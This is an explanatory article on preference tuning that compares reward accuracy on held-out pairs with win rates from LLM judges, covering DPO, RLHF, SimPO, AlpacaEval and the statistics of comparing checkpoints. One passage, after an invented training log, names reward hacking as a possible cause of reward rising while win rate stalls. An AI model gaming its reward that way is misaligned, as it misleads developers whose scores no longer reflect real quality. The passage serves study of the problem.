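# Reward accuracy and win rates as conflicting signals in preference tuning

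## Preference tuning and the two kinds of score it produces

Preference tuning is a late stage in building an AI assistant. Developers take pairs of responses to the same prompt, each with a judgment of which response is better, and adjust a language model to favor the better kind. Before this, in pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how a base model from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives the right name, then continues with text about a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3, a fully tuned model of the same size, gives the name and the dates of both terms, then stops.

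Post-training is everything between the two. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes it as a sequence of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Most new research is now on the last stage, but preference tuning remains standard. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, calls it one of the three key methods in current recipes.

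People who run preference tuning track two scores. Reward accuracy is how often the model, or the reward behind it, ranks pairs of existing responses correctly. Win rate is how often a judge prefers the model's new responses to another model's. The two scores don't always rise together, though one would expect them to.

### From demonstrations to preference pairs

Preference tuning usually starts from a model trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People, or now more often stronger models, write good responses to a set of prompts, and developers train the base model to imitate them with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 such prompts for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that established the recipe. SFT trains the model to answer prompts but doesn't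 show it what a worse answer looks like, because each example has no alternative response for comparison. Developers usually keep a frozen copy of the SFT model as the reference model and measure every later change against it.

Preference pairs supply the comparison between responses that SFT data lacks. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled preferred and the other dispreferred. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so their 33,000 prompts produced several times as many pairs.

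As Lambert points out, these labels mark a response only as better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Labelers also disagree with one another. Those who worked on InstructGPT, whom the team had screened and trained, agreed 72.6% of the time. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the vast majority of public datasets either use a single rater or release only the aggregate verdict, so readers can't tell a narrow majority from a unanimous vote.

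Most popular datasets today don't use human raters. Instead, a strong model scores responses from several other models, and the developer pairs the highest-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. A newer approach, delta learning, can skip the scoring. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes pairs in which the preferred response always comes from Qwen3-32B and the dispreferred one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, on the theory that the model being trained learns from the gap in quality between the two responses, whatever their absolute quality. *Olmo 3* (2025) combines such pairs with others judged by a GPT model. Its developers noticed that preference-data pipelines often promote wordy responses, and they took steps to reduce the length bias in their pairs.

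### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from pairs, one needs a rule that connects the quality of two responses to the choice between them. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

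$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a reward of 4 has no meaning on its own.

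The Bradley-Terry model makes a stronger assumption about preferences than it may seem. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives a small example. If people prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, the model fixes the probability of preferring A to C at about 0.778. Real raters' preferences need not match that figure.

### Two routes from pairs to a tuned model

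The older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, typically a copy of the SFT model whose final layer they have replaced so that it outputs a single number. They fit it by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the dispreferred one. Then the policy, which is the language model under training seen as a probability distribution over responses, generates responses to a stream of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The full objective contains a penalty:

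$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly this movement is penalized. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and its scores become unreliable on responses far from the kind it was trained on. Without a penalty, the policy might also produce only a handful of high-scoring responses.

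Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shorter route, known as DPO. They started from a known result: for any given reward, the best policy under the penalized objective is the reference model's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divided by a normalizing sum $Z(x)$ over all possible responses. That sum is too expensive to compute. But one can turn the formula round and express the reward through the policy:

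$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimize directly on the pairs, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

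The first term inside the brackets is the implicit reward of the preferred response. It equals $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability of that response to the reference model's. It is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. The second term is the same quantity for the dispreferred response, and the difference between the two is the reward margin. The logistic function converts the margin into the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater would agree with the label. The negative logarithm is small when that probability is close to one, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all pairs. As in RLHF, $\beta$ controls how far the policy moves from the reference model. With a smaller $\beta$, the policy has to move further to reach the same margin.

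In an invented example, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −120 and the dispreferred one −110. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Later the policy gives the two responses −118 and −115. The implicit rewards are now 0.2 and −0.5, the margin is 0.7, the Bradley-Terry probability is 67% and the loss has dropped to 0.40. The policy still gives the dispreferred response the higher probability, so reward accuracy (the share of pairs with a positive margin) and ranking accuracy (the share in which the preferred response is more probable) can differ.

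The gradient of the loss raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one. Each pair's weight is close to one when the implicit reward strongly favors the dispreferred response, and close to zero when it already favors the preferred response by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. The policy does not generate any responses during this calculation.

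### Fixed responses and fresh ones

The first score, preference accuracy, takes little extra work. Developers hold some pairs back from training and count how many the model ranks correctly. In DPO, the standard code that Lambert reproduces already computes the implicit rewards needed for this count, for both responses in every batch, only for logging. The win rate takes more work. The policy has to write new responses to a set of prompts, and a judge, either a person or another language model (an LLM judge), compares each with the response of a fixed baseline model. The raw win rate is the judge's average preference for the model under evaluation.

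In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported both kinds of score for InstructGPT. Their reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of a held-out group with 69.6%. InstructGPT had a win rate of 73.4% against the largest SFT model. These figures are similar only by coincidence, since the accuracy belongs to the reward models and the win rate to the policy, which are separate networks. In DPO, one network both ranks the pairs and writes the responses, which makes it tempting to use either score as a substitute for the other.

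A win rate is also meaningful only for a given baseline, set of prompts and judge. In the DPO experiments of 2023, a policy tuned to summarize Reddit posts won about 61% of comparisons with human-written summaries, with GPT-4 as judge. It won 36% on news articles, which were not part of its preference tuning. The judge's instructions also mattered. When the same team compared DPO summaries with an RLHF model's, GPT-4 preferred the DPO summaries 47% of the time when given a simple prompt and 54% when the prompt also asked about concision. Human raters preferred them 58% of the time.

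More fundamentally, the two scores differ in where the responses come from. On-policy measures use responses that the current model generates, while off-policy measures use responses fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues classify win rate as on-policy and ranking accuracy as off-policy, and reward accuracy on held-out pairs is off-policy for the same reason. The distinction also applies to training. RLHF trains on fresh responses from the policy, while DPO in its basic form trains on a fixed collection. In the rest of reinforcement learning, on-policy data must come from exactly the current version of the model, but in preference tuning, people often call data on-policy if they come from the SFT checkpoint where tuning began. Even by this looser definition, the Qwen pairs described above are off-policy unless the model being tuned is Qwen.

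Zhang and Ranganath argue that reward accuracy counts every held-out pair equally, regardless of how often the policy would produce such responses, so a model can score well for correctly ranking text it would almost never write. They require an evaluation to follow the preferences in the data and to weight each response by how often the model generates it. They then prove that only a win rate, or a version of it with the preference probabilities rescaled in an order-preserving way, meets both conditions. The argument is convincing as far as it goes, but it concerns the preferences of the people the developer cares about, and in practice an LLM judge takes their place.

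A successful fit to fixed preference pairs may guarantee little about downstream performance. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* describes a recent case in which DPO converged on the first attempt, yet the tuned model did worse on downstream benchmarks than the SFT checkpoint it had started from. The same recipe caused no such trouble in a model with a more conventional architecture. The developers switched off two mechanisms that spread work across the parts of the network, and DPO then improved response quality without harming reasoning, so the pairs themselves were apparently fine.

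### An invented training log

Suppose an experimenter runs DPO and evaluates an early and a late checkpoint. The figures below are invented, but the number of prompts, 805, matches the size of AlpacaEval, a widely used automatic benchmark.

| Checkpoint | Reward accuracy on 2,000 held-out pairs | Raw win rate on 805 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 63% | 20.1% |
| Late | 72% | 20.6% |

The implicit reward ranks 1,260 pairs correctly in the early row and 1,440 in the late row, while the gain in win rate is equivalent to about four prompts. The run has therefore gone well as measured by reward accuracy, even though the win rate has barely changed.

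These results have several possible explanations. The responses may have improved, with 805 prompts being too few to show it. The policy may have become better at telling other models' responses apart but no better at writing its own. It may also be reward hacking, meaning that it has gained reward through behaviour that does not deliver the intended quality. Rafailov and colleagues saw a milder case in 2023, when the win rate of their dialogue model fell slightly during training. They asked whether this was overoptimization, which is training past the point where further gains on the proxy lower true quality, and left the question to future work. The four numbers in the table are not enough to determine which explanation is right, and it is not obvious which further measurement would be.

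## What accuracy on held-out pairs measures

In the invented training log, reward accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 63% to 72%. Researchers calculate such figures from at least four different scores, sometimes under the same name, and a model that does well on one score can do badly on another.

### Four scores

In RLHF, the accuracy of the separate reward model is the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write this for $N$ pairs as

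$$\mathrm{acc}(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum \Big(\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_w) > r(x,y_l)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_w) = r(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ stands for 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 if it does not, so a tie counts as half.

DPO's reward accuracy uses the same formula with the implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. $\beta$ doesn't affect the count, because it scales both rewards equally. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that this accuracy measures how often the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's is higher under the policy than under the reference model.

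Ranking accuracy counts the pairs in which $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \geq \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, without using the reference model. Chen and colleagues consider it the more useful of the two in practice because users get responses sampled from the policy, not from a ratio of two models. They acknowledge that it puts longer responses at a disadvantage, and preferred responses are usually longer. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every extra token lowers it.

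Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes most of this handicap and gives ranking accuracy per token. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, built a training method on this score. Their reward is

$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. When people report reward accuracy for a SimPO model, they are therefore reporting ranking accuracy per token.

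### One pair, different verdicts

Suppose the preferred response in a pair has 60 tokens and the dispreferred one 40. The log-probabilities below are invented, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Score | Preferred | Dispreferred | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −120 | −100 | Wrong |
| Log-probability, policy after DPO | −118 | −110 | Wrong |
| Implicit reward after DPO | 0.2 | −1.0 | Right |
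| Log-probability per token, reference model | −2.00 | −2.50 | Right |
| Log-probability per token, policy after DPO | −1.97 | −2.75 | Right |

The reference model gives the dispreferred response about 485 million times the probability of the preferred one ($e^{20}$). After DPO the factor is about 3,000 ($e^{8}$). The implicit reward measures this improvement, so it ranks the pair correctly even though the raw likelihood still ranks it wrongly. The per-token likelihood also ranks the pair correctly, but it did so before training, so this isn't a result of DPO. A separate reward model's ranking can't be worked out from these numbers, because it comes from a different network.

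### How far the loss must fall

Theorem 4.1 of Chen and colleagues gives the exact point at which the ranking changes. Let $c$ be the reference model's log-probability for the dispreferred response minus its log-probability for the preferred one, here 20. The DPO reward margin can then be written as

$$\beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + c\big)$$

The policy ranks the pair correctly when the difference between the first two terms is at least zero, so the margin is at least $\beta c$. Since the loss falls as the margin grows, the ranking is correct if and only if the loss on that pair is at most $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$.

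In the example, $\beta c$ is 2, so the threshold is about 0.127. The loss starts at 0.693, as it does for every pair, and is 0.263 at the present margin of 1.2. It has fallen by more than half, but the raw ranking is still wrong. If $c$ were 50, the loss would have to fall to about 0.007. A smaller $\beta$ raises the threshold but doesn't make the task easier, because the policy must still close the same gap in log-probability.

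The pair's weight in the gradient also falls during training, from 0.5 at the start to 0.23 now and 0.12 at the threshold. Between the start and the threshold, the policy has improved on the reference model but still gives the dispreferred response the higher probability. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this region the "undesirable solution space" and argue that policies can get stuck there because the gradient shrinks.

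A wrong ranking isn't always a training failure, however. Chen and colleagues also derive what a perfectly optimized policy would do if developers knew the true share of raters, $\alpha$, who prefer $y_w$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For the pair above, this ideal policy ranks the preferred response first only if more than 88% of raters prefer it. If 77% do, the ideal policy leaves the dispreferred response about 3,000 times more probable, as the table shows, because the raters' preference is too weak to offset the much higher probability the reference model gives that response.

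Using Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model and a $\beta$ of 0.1, Yang and colleagues estimated that even the best policy under the RLHF objective would rank 45.5% of their preference pairs wrongly. The reference model's log-probability gaps had a standard deviation of about 47, while the reward differences, divided by $\beta$, averaged only 0.20. That average depends on the scale of the reward scores and may understate how strong the preferences are. But even a reward difference of 1, equivalent to a 73% preference, would shift a gap by only 10.

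Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization, requires the policy to reach an extra margin. They tested it on reference models that they had deliberately made worse by fine-tuning on dispreferred responses. From these models, DPO reached length-adjusted win rates of 15% to 17% on AlpacaEval 2, and the new method reached 24% to 28%. It's less clear that correcting wrong rankings caused the gain. In a separate comparison from a model that had not been degraded, a simpler fix that treats every wrong ranking in the reference model as a tie reached only 23.9%, against 34.0% for the full method.

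### How well tuned models rank

In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of well-known tuned models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO, and found it below 60% across common preference datasets. For one dataset, the AlpacaFarm validation set, they also had the proportion of raters who agreed with each label, so they could compute the ideal accuracy. The ideal depends on $\beta$, so the table gives the median over a range of $\beta$ values.

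| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal | Per-token accuracy | Per-token ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The alignment gap, which is the difference between actual and ideal accuracy, ranges from 19 to 59 percentage points. All four models have a raw ranking accuracy below 50%. Length is a likely reason, since their per-token accuracies are slightly above 50%.

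The ideal figures are probably too high. When all raters agreed on a pair, Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ just below 1, and the resulting odds, raised to the power $1/\beta$, outweigh almost any preference of the reference model. A unanimous vote among a few raters doesn't justify an $\alpha$ that close to 1. Yang and colleagues start from reward scores, and their estimate implies a far lower ceiling. The accuracies are low however one measures the strength of a preference, but the size of the alignment gap depends heavily on that measure.

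Chen and colleagues tracked how rankings change during training by running DPO on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, using a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They sorted 1,000 training pairs by whether the reference model and the current policy each ranked them correctly. The loss fell and the reward margins grew throughout. Yet by the point of lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop, DPO had corrected less than 10% of the pairs that the reference model got wrong. Most of the growth in margin came from pairs that were already ranked correctly. Substantial corrections came only long after the model had begun to overfit.

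This experiment used training pairs, on which the policy should do best. The hard pairs were much longer than the easy ones, and the easy ones tended to have clearer labels. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses beforehand didn't raise ranking accuracy much. The experiment covers one dataset and models that are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on the dataset or the models.

### SimPO and the choice of likelihood

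Meng and colleagues found the same disagreement between scores with per-token likelihood. Among the UltraFeedback training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the average log-likelihood ranked almost half the other way. (UltraFeedback is a large dataset of responses from several models, with GPT-4 as judge.) They concluded that DPO trains one quantity while generation depends on another, and designed SimPO to remove the mismatch. Its loss is

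$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y_w) - r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y_l) - \gamma\big)\big]$$

SimPO's target margin $\gamma$ is the amount by which the preferred response's reward should exceed the rejected response's. It affects training but not how accuracy is counted, since a pair counts as correct whenever the preferred response has the higher reward.

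It is debatable whether per-token likelihood is what guides generation. Meng and colleagues say it approximately is, and point to its use in beam search, a decoding method that keeps several candidate texts and ranks them. Chen and colleagues object that it's unclear how one would sample from a length-normalized likelihood. They are right about ordinary sampling, where the policy draws one token at a time and the probability of a whole response is the unnormalized product of the token probabilities. But the difference between these products for a 60-token and a 40-token response reflects length more than quality. Dividing by length clearly helps at least in training, where Meng and colleagues found that the model produced long, repetitive text without it.

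They also report that SimPO has higher reward accuracy than DPO on held-out pairs, and interpret this as evidence that its reward generalizes better. But each method is scored by its own reward, which makes the comparison less direct. SimPO's accuracy includes pairs that the starting model already ranked correctly by average log-probability per token, like the one in the table above. DPO's implicit reward is zero for every response when training starts, so its accuracy reflects only changes made during training.

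In 2024, SimPO's models had length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 up to 6.4 points higher than DPO's. The lead was 4.4 points when training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two years later, Yang and colleagues started from the same model and found a lead of only 0.8 points, with DPO slightly ahead without the length adjustment. So it's hard to say how much of SimPO's original advantage came from the better match between reward and likelihood.

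### Two scores in one comparison

*AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of how easily these measures get mixed. The paper describes a ByteDance system that plans video advertisements for TikTok. A language model that can also read images and video chooses editing strategies, then writes a draft that other tools turn into a video. The team showed users groups of twelve videos and formed preference pairs from the model outputs behind the videos with the highest and lowest click-through rates. They report that average preference accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 50.18% to 57.41% after DPO on these pairs.

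The two figures measure different things. An appendix states that the team scored the SFT model by the likelihood of each output and the DPO model by its log-ratio to the SFT model. This is understandable because the SFT model's implicit reward relative to itself is always zero, so every pair is a tie, and their formula gives no credit for ties. But changing the score can produce a gain on its own. Scored this way, the pair in the worked example would count as wrong before training and right afterwards, even though its likelihood ranking never changed.

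The 57.41% accuracy is still meaningful when compared with chance. Each of the two stages has 5,000 held-out pairs, so random error is about 0.7 points per stage, and the log-ratio clearly carries some information about which advertisement does better. The accuracy doesn't show whether the DPO model gives the better output the higher probability. To find that out, the team would have to score both models by likelihood. In live tests, the system's click-through rate rose by 2.72% over the SFT version, but only after a further round of reinforcement learning, so the gain can't all be attributed to DPO.

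Other recent work also blurs the distinction between reward accuracy and ranking accuracy. *AMaPO* (2025), which proposes another variant of DPO, defines ranking accuracy by likelihood, then states that the sign of the training score is equivalent to ranking accuracy for the vast majority of DPO-style methods. This is false for DPO itself whenever the reference model's gap is large enough, as the worked pair shows. *Reward Auditor* (2025), a method for testing reward models, uses the log-ratio for DPO models but sets the reference probability to 1 when no reference model is available. The score then depends only on the policy's likelihood, so what looks like reward accuracy is ranking accuracy.

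### What all four scores leave out

Accuracy ignores the size of the margin, so it can hide real differences. A pair ranked correctly by a margin of 0.01 counts as much as one ranked correctly by a margin of 10, and small and large errors also count equally. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) compared variants of DPO by their accuracy and by how closely their reward margins tracked the true differences in UltraFeedback scores. The most accurate variant, about 8 points ahead of the nearest baseline, did substantially worse on one standard measure of correlation than a less accurate variant.

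Accuracy is also calculated as if every label were correct. If 15% of the labels are wrong at random, a model that ranks every pair correctly scores only 85%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 71%. Such noise can arise in the advertising data, for which Bu and colleagues required at least 1,000 views per video. If twelve equally good videos each had 1,000 views and a true click rate of 2%, the most and least clicked would typically differ by about 14 clicks by chance, and the pair would still get a label. For a separate model that judges video quality, the team kept only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the hard cases, so accuracy on these pairs isn't comparable with accuracy on unfiltered pairs.

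Zhang and Ranganath's objection to reward accuracy applies to all four scores, because none measures how likely the policy is to write either response. If the log-probabilities in the worked pair had ended at −125 and −117, the margin, the loss and all the rankings would be the same, though both responses would have become less likely. Razin and colleagues constructed an extreme case by training a small model, Pythia-1B, on pairs of proposed routes through a graph. The preferred route was a Hamiltonian cycle, which visits every point once and returns to the start, and the dispreferred one was not. The model's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than an explicit reward model did. But the model generated no correct routes itself, even for the graphs it had trained on.

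They also prove that a policy can separate correct from incorrect responses by a reward margin $\delta$ without multiplying the probability of a correct response by more than $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. With a margin of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model would find a correct route once in a trillion attempts, the tuned model can have perfect accuracy and still find one only once in 45 million.

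### Pairs from new distributions

Held-out pairs usually come from the same dataset as the training pairs, but in use a reward has to rank responses to other prompts or from other models. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared DPO's implicit reward with explicit reward models under such changes. They trained both kinds from the same three language models on one of three preference datasets, then tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from other datasets.

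On familiar data, the explicit reward model and the implicit reward were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On unfamiliar data, the explicit model was ahead in 95%, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3 points on average and by up to 7. The difference also affected further training. When Lin and colleagues used each reward to label new responses for two more rounds of DPO, the model trained with the explicit reward reached a length-adjusted win rate of 13.9% against GPT-4, and the other reached 11.1%.

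Razin and colleagues offer an explanation based on how each kind of reward is computed. An explicit reward model computes its score from a hidden representation, the list of numbers the network uses to encode the whole response. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so raising the reward of one usually raises the reward of the other. The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. If training makes "Yes" more probable as an opening word, "Certainly" may become less probable, so a paraphrase of a preferred response can lose reward if it opens with "Certainly". In a controlled test, they trained both kinds of reward to favor responses that agree with a statement over responses that disagree. Both were perfect on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, while the implicit rewards were right only about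 2% of the time.

With real datasets and six language models of up to 8 billion parameters, the differences were smaller and didn't all point the same way:

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
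| Math | Math from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward loses the most accuracy when the wording changes but the subject stays the same. When the subject changes, it is at least as accurate as the explicit model. Razin and colleagues ruled out some other causes. The log-ratio is not responsible, for example, because implicit rewards computed without a reference model had the same weakness.

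The two studies disagree in places. Lin and colleagues found no gap between implicit and explicit rewards on familiar chat data, where Razin and colleagues found one of more than 10 points. When Lin and colleagues trained a small model on UltraFeedback, its implicit reward scored 72% on reasoning tasks, against 83% for the explicit reward. Razin and colleagues trained on the same dataset and found the implicit reward better on math and code. Lin and colleagues also found the implicit reward better on reasoning when they used a different chat dataset. The choice of training data evidently matters a good deal, and neither team can yet predict which kind of reward will do better on a new subject.

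*RMGAP* (2026), a more recent test of varied preferences, reports 55.4% accuracy for the implicit reward of a DPO-tuned Tulu 3 model and 70.0% for the best explicit reward model shown alongside it. The models differ in their training data and in how they compute rewards, so the test can't isolate the cause of the gap. But it does show that an implicit reward can score close to chance on pairs unlike those it learned from.

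## How a raw win rate is computed and how precise it is

A win rate usually comes from a fairly small set of prompts, so it is much less precise than accuracy measured on a few thousand held-out pairs, and a real improvement can easily go unnoticed.

### AlpacaEval step by step

AlpacaEval, the benchmark in the invented training log, has 805 fixed instructions from five older datasets. Most are short. EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, gives their average length as 165 characters. An evaluation has four steps:

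1. The model under evaluation writes one response to each instruction.
2. The software pairs it with the baseline model's stored response to the same instruction.
3. The software puts the two responses in random order, because judges tend to favor the one they see first, and sends them to an LLM judge.
4. The judge returns the probability that the evaluated model's response is the better one. The software averages these probabilities over all instructions and multiplies by 100.

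Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write this as

$$\mathrm{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[f(z_m, z_b, x)\big]$$

where $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the responses of the model $m$ and the baseline $b$ to instruction $x$, and $f$ is the judge's verdict between 0 and 1. This average can differ from the share of wins. If the judge returns 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 on four prompts, the win rate is 45%, though the model is the favorite on only one of them.

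A model compared with itself gets exactly 50%, because each pair of identical responses counts as half a win. If the model and the baseline swap roles, the win rate becomes 100% minus its old value. But win rates against a common baseline don't determine which of two models would win a direct comparison. A model with 60% could lose to one with 55%, because a judge's preferences may not follow a single scale of quality.

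AlpacaEval's result files store each verdict as a number from 1 to 2, where 2 is full preference for the evaluated model. The win rate is the average of the verdicts after subtracting 1 from each. The documentation, PyPI's *AlpacaEval*, gives this formula correctly, but a line next to it reverses the scale for version 2.

The two versions of the benchmark use the same instructions but give very different numbers:

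| | AlpacaEval 1 (2023) | AlpacaEval 2 (January 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Verdict | Win, loss or tie | Probability |
| Win rate of GPT-4 | 95.3% | 23.6% |
| Win rate of Alpaca 7B | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In version 2, the judge answers with a single token naming the better response, and the software derives the verdict from the probabilities the judge assigns to the possible answers.

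### The error of a single win rate

The 805 instructions are a sample of what users might ask, and a different sample would give a somewhat different win rate. If every verdict is yes or no, the standard error in percentage points is

$$\mathrm{SE} = 100\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

where $p$ is the win rate as a fraction and $N$ the number of instructions. With 805 instructions this is about 1.4 points at a win rate of 20% and 1.8 points at 50%, where it is largest.

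*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example with yes-or-no verdicts. It studies Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which repeats DPO in rounds. In each round, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt, a stronger model rates them along with a response of its own, and DPO trains on pairs whose ratings differ by some minimum margin. With GPT-4o as judge, the best Llama model won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one. Its win rate is 48.26%, with a standard error of 1.76 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 44.8% to 51.7%, so the model could be slightly better or clearly worse than GPT-4o by this judge's verdicts.

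Having the judge return probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts can reduce the standard error, because verdicts with a given average vary most when each is either 0 or 1. Suppose a judge returns 0.9 on one instruction in eight and 0.1 on the others. The win rate is again 20%, but the standard error is 0.9 points instead of 1.4. If the judge is rarely unsure, so that its probabilities are nearly always close to 0 or 1, the win rate is hardly more precise than with yes-or-no verdicts.

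The standard error doesn't account for mistakes that the judge makes consistently. According to the documentation on PyPI, the GPT-4 judge of AlpacaEval 1 agreed with the majority of human annotators 69.2% of the time, slightly more than a single annotator did (65.7%). Where the judge's preferences consistently differ from people's, adding instructions reduces the standard error but doesn't remove the bias. The standard error also excludes variation between training runs, which experimenters can estimate only by training the same model several times.

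### Comparing two checkpoints

The difference between two runs has a larger error. If the runs are independent and both have win rates near 20%, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2} \times 1.4$, or about 2.0 points. An observed difference then has to exceed 3.9 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. A true gain of 3.9 points would fail this test about half the time. The true gain has to be about 5.6 points for an 80% chance of detection.

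In the invented log, the raw win rate rose from 20.1% to 20.6%. If we treat the two results as independent, they are compatible with any change from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 4.4. A gain of 4.4 points would mean that the late checkpoint wins over a fifth more often than the early one. Reward accuracy rose from 63% to 72% on 2,000 held-out pairs, with a standard error of about 1 point for each checkpoint and 1.5 for the difference. That gain is six standard errors, so chance can't plausibly explain it. The two scores may appear to conflict only because the win rate is measured less precisely.

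A paired comparison estimates the difference between two checkpoints more precisely from the same data. Both checkpoints answered the same instructions, some of which are easy or hard for both, and subtracting the verdicts instruction by instruction removes this shared variation. AlpacaEval helps by deriving the random order from the instruction, so the judge sees both checkpoints in the same position. With yes-or-no verdicts, the standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of the number of instructions on which the verdict changed, divided by 805.

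Suppose the early checkpoint won 162 comparisons and the late one 166, with 52 losses turning into wins and 48 wins into losses. The standard error of the difference is then 10/805, or 1.2 points, and the confidence interval runs from −1.9 to +2.9 points. If the verdicts for the two checkpoints were unrelated, we would expect about 261 changes and a standard error of 2.0 points, as before. Pairing therefore helps most when the models behave similarly, as checkpoints from a single run usually do.

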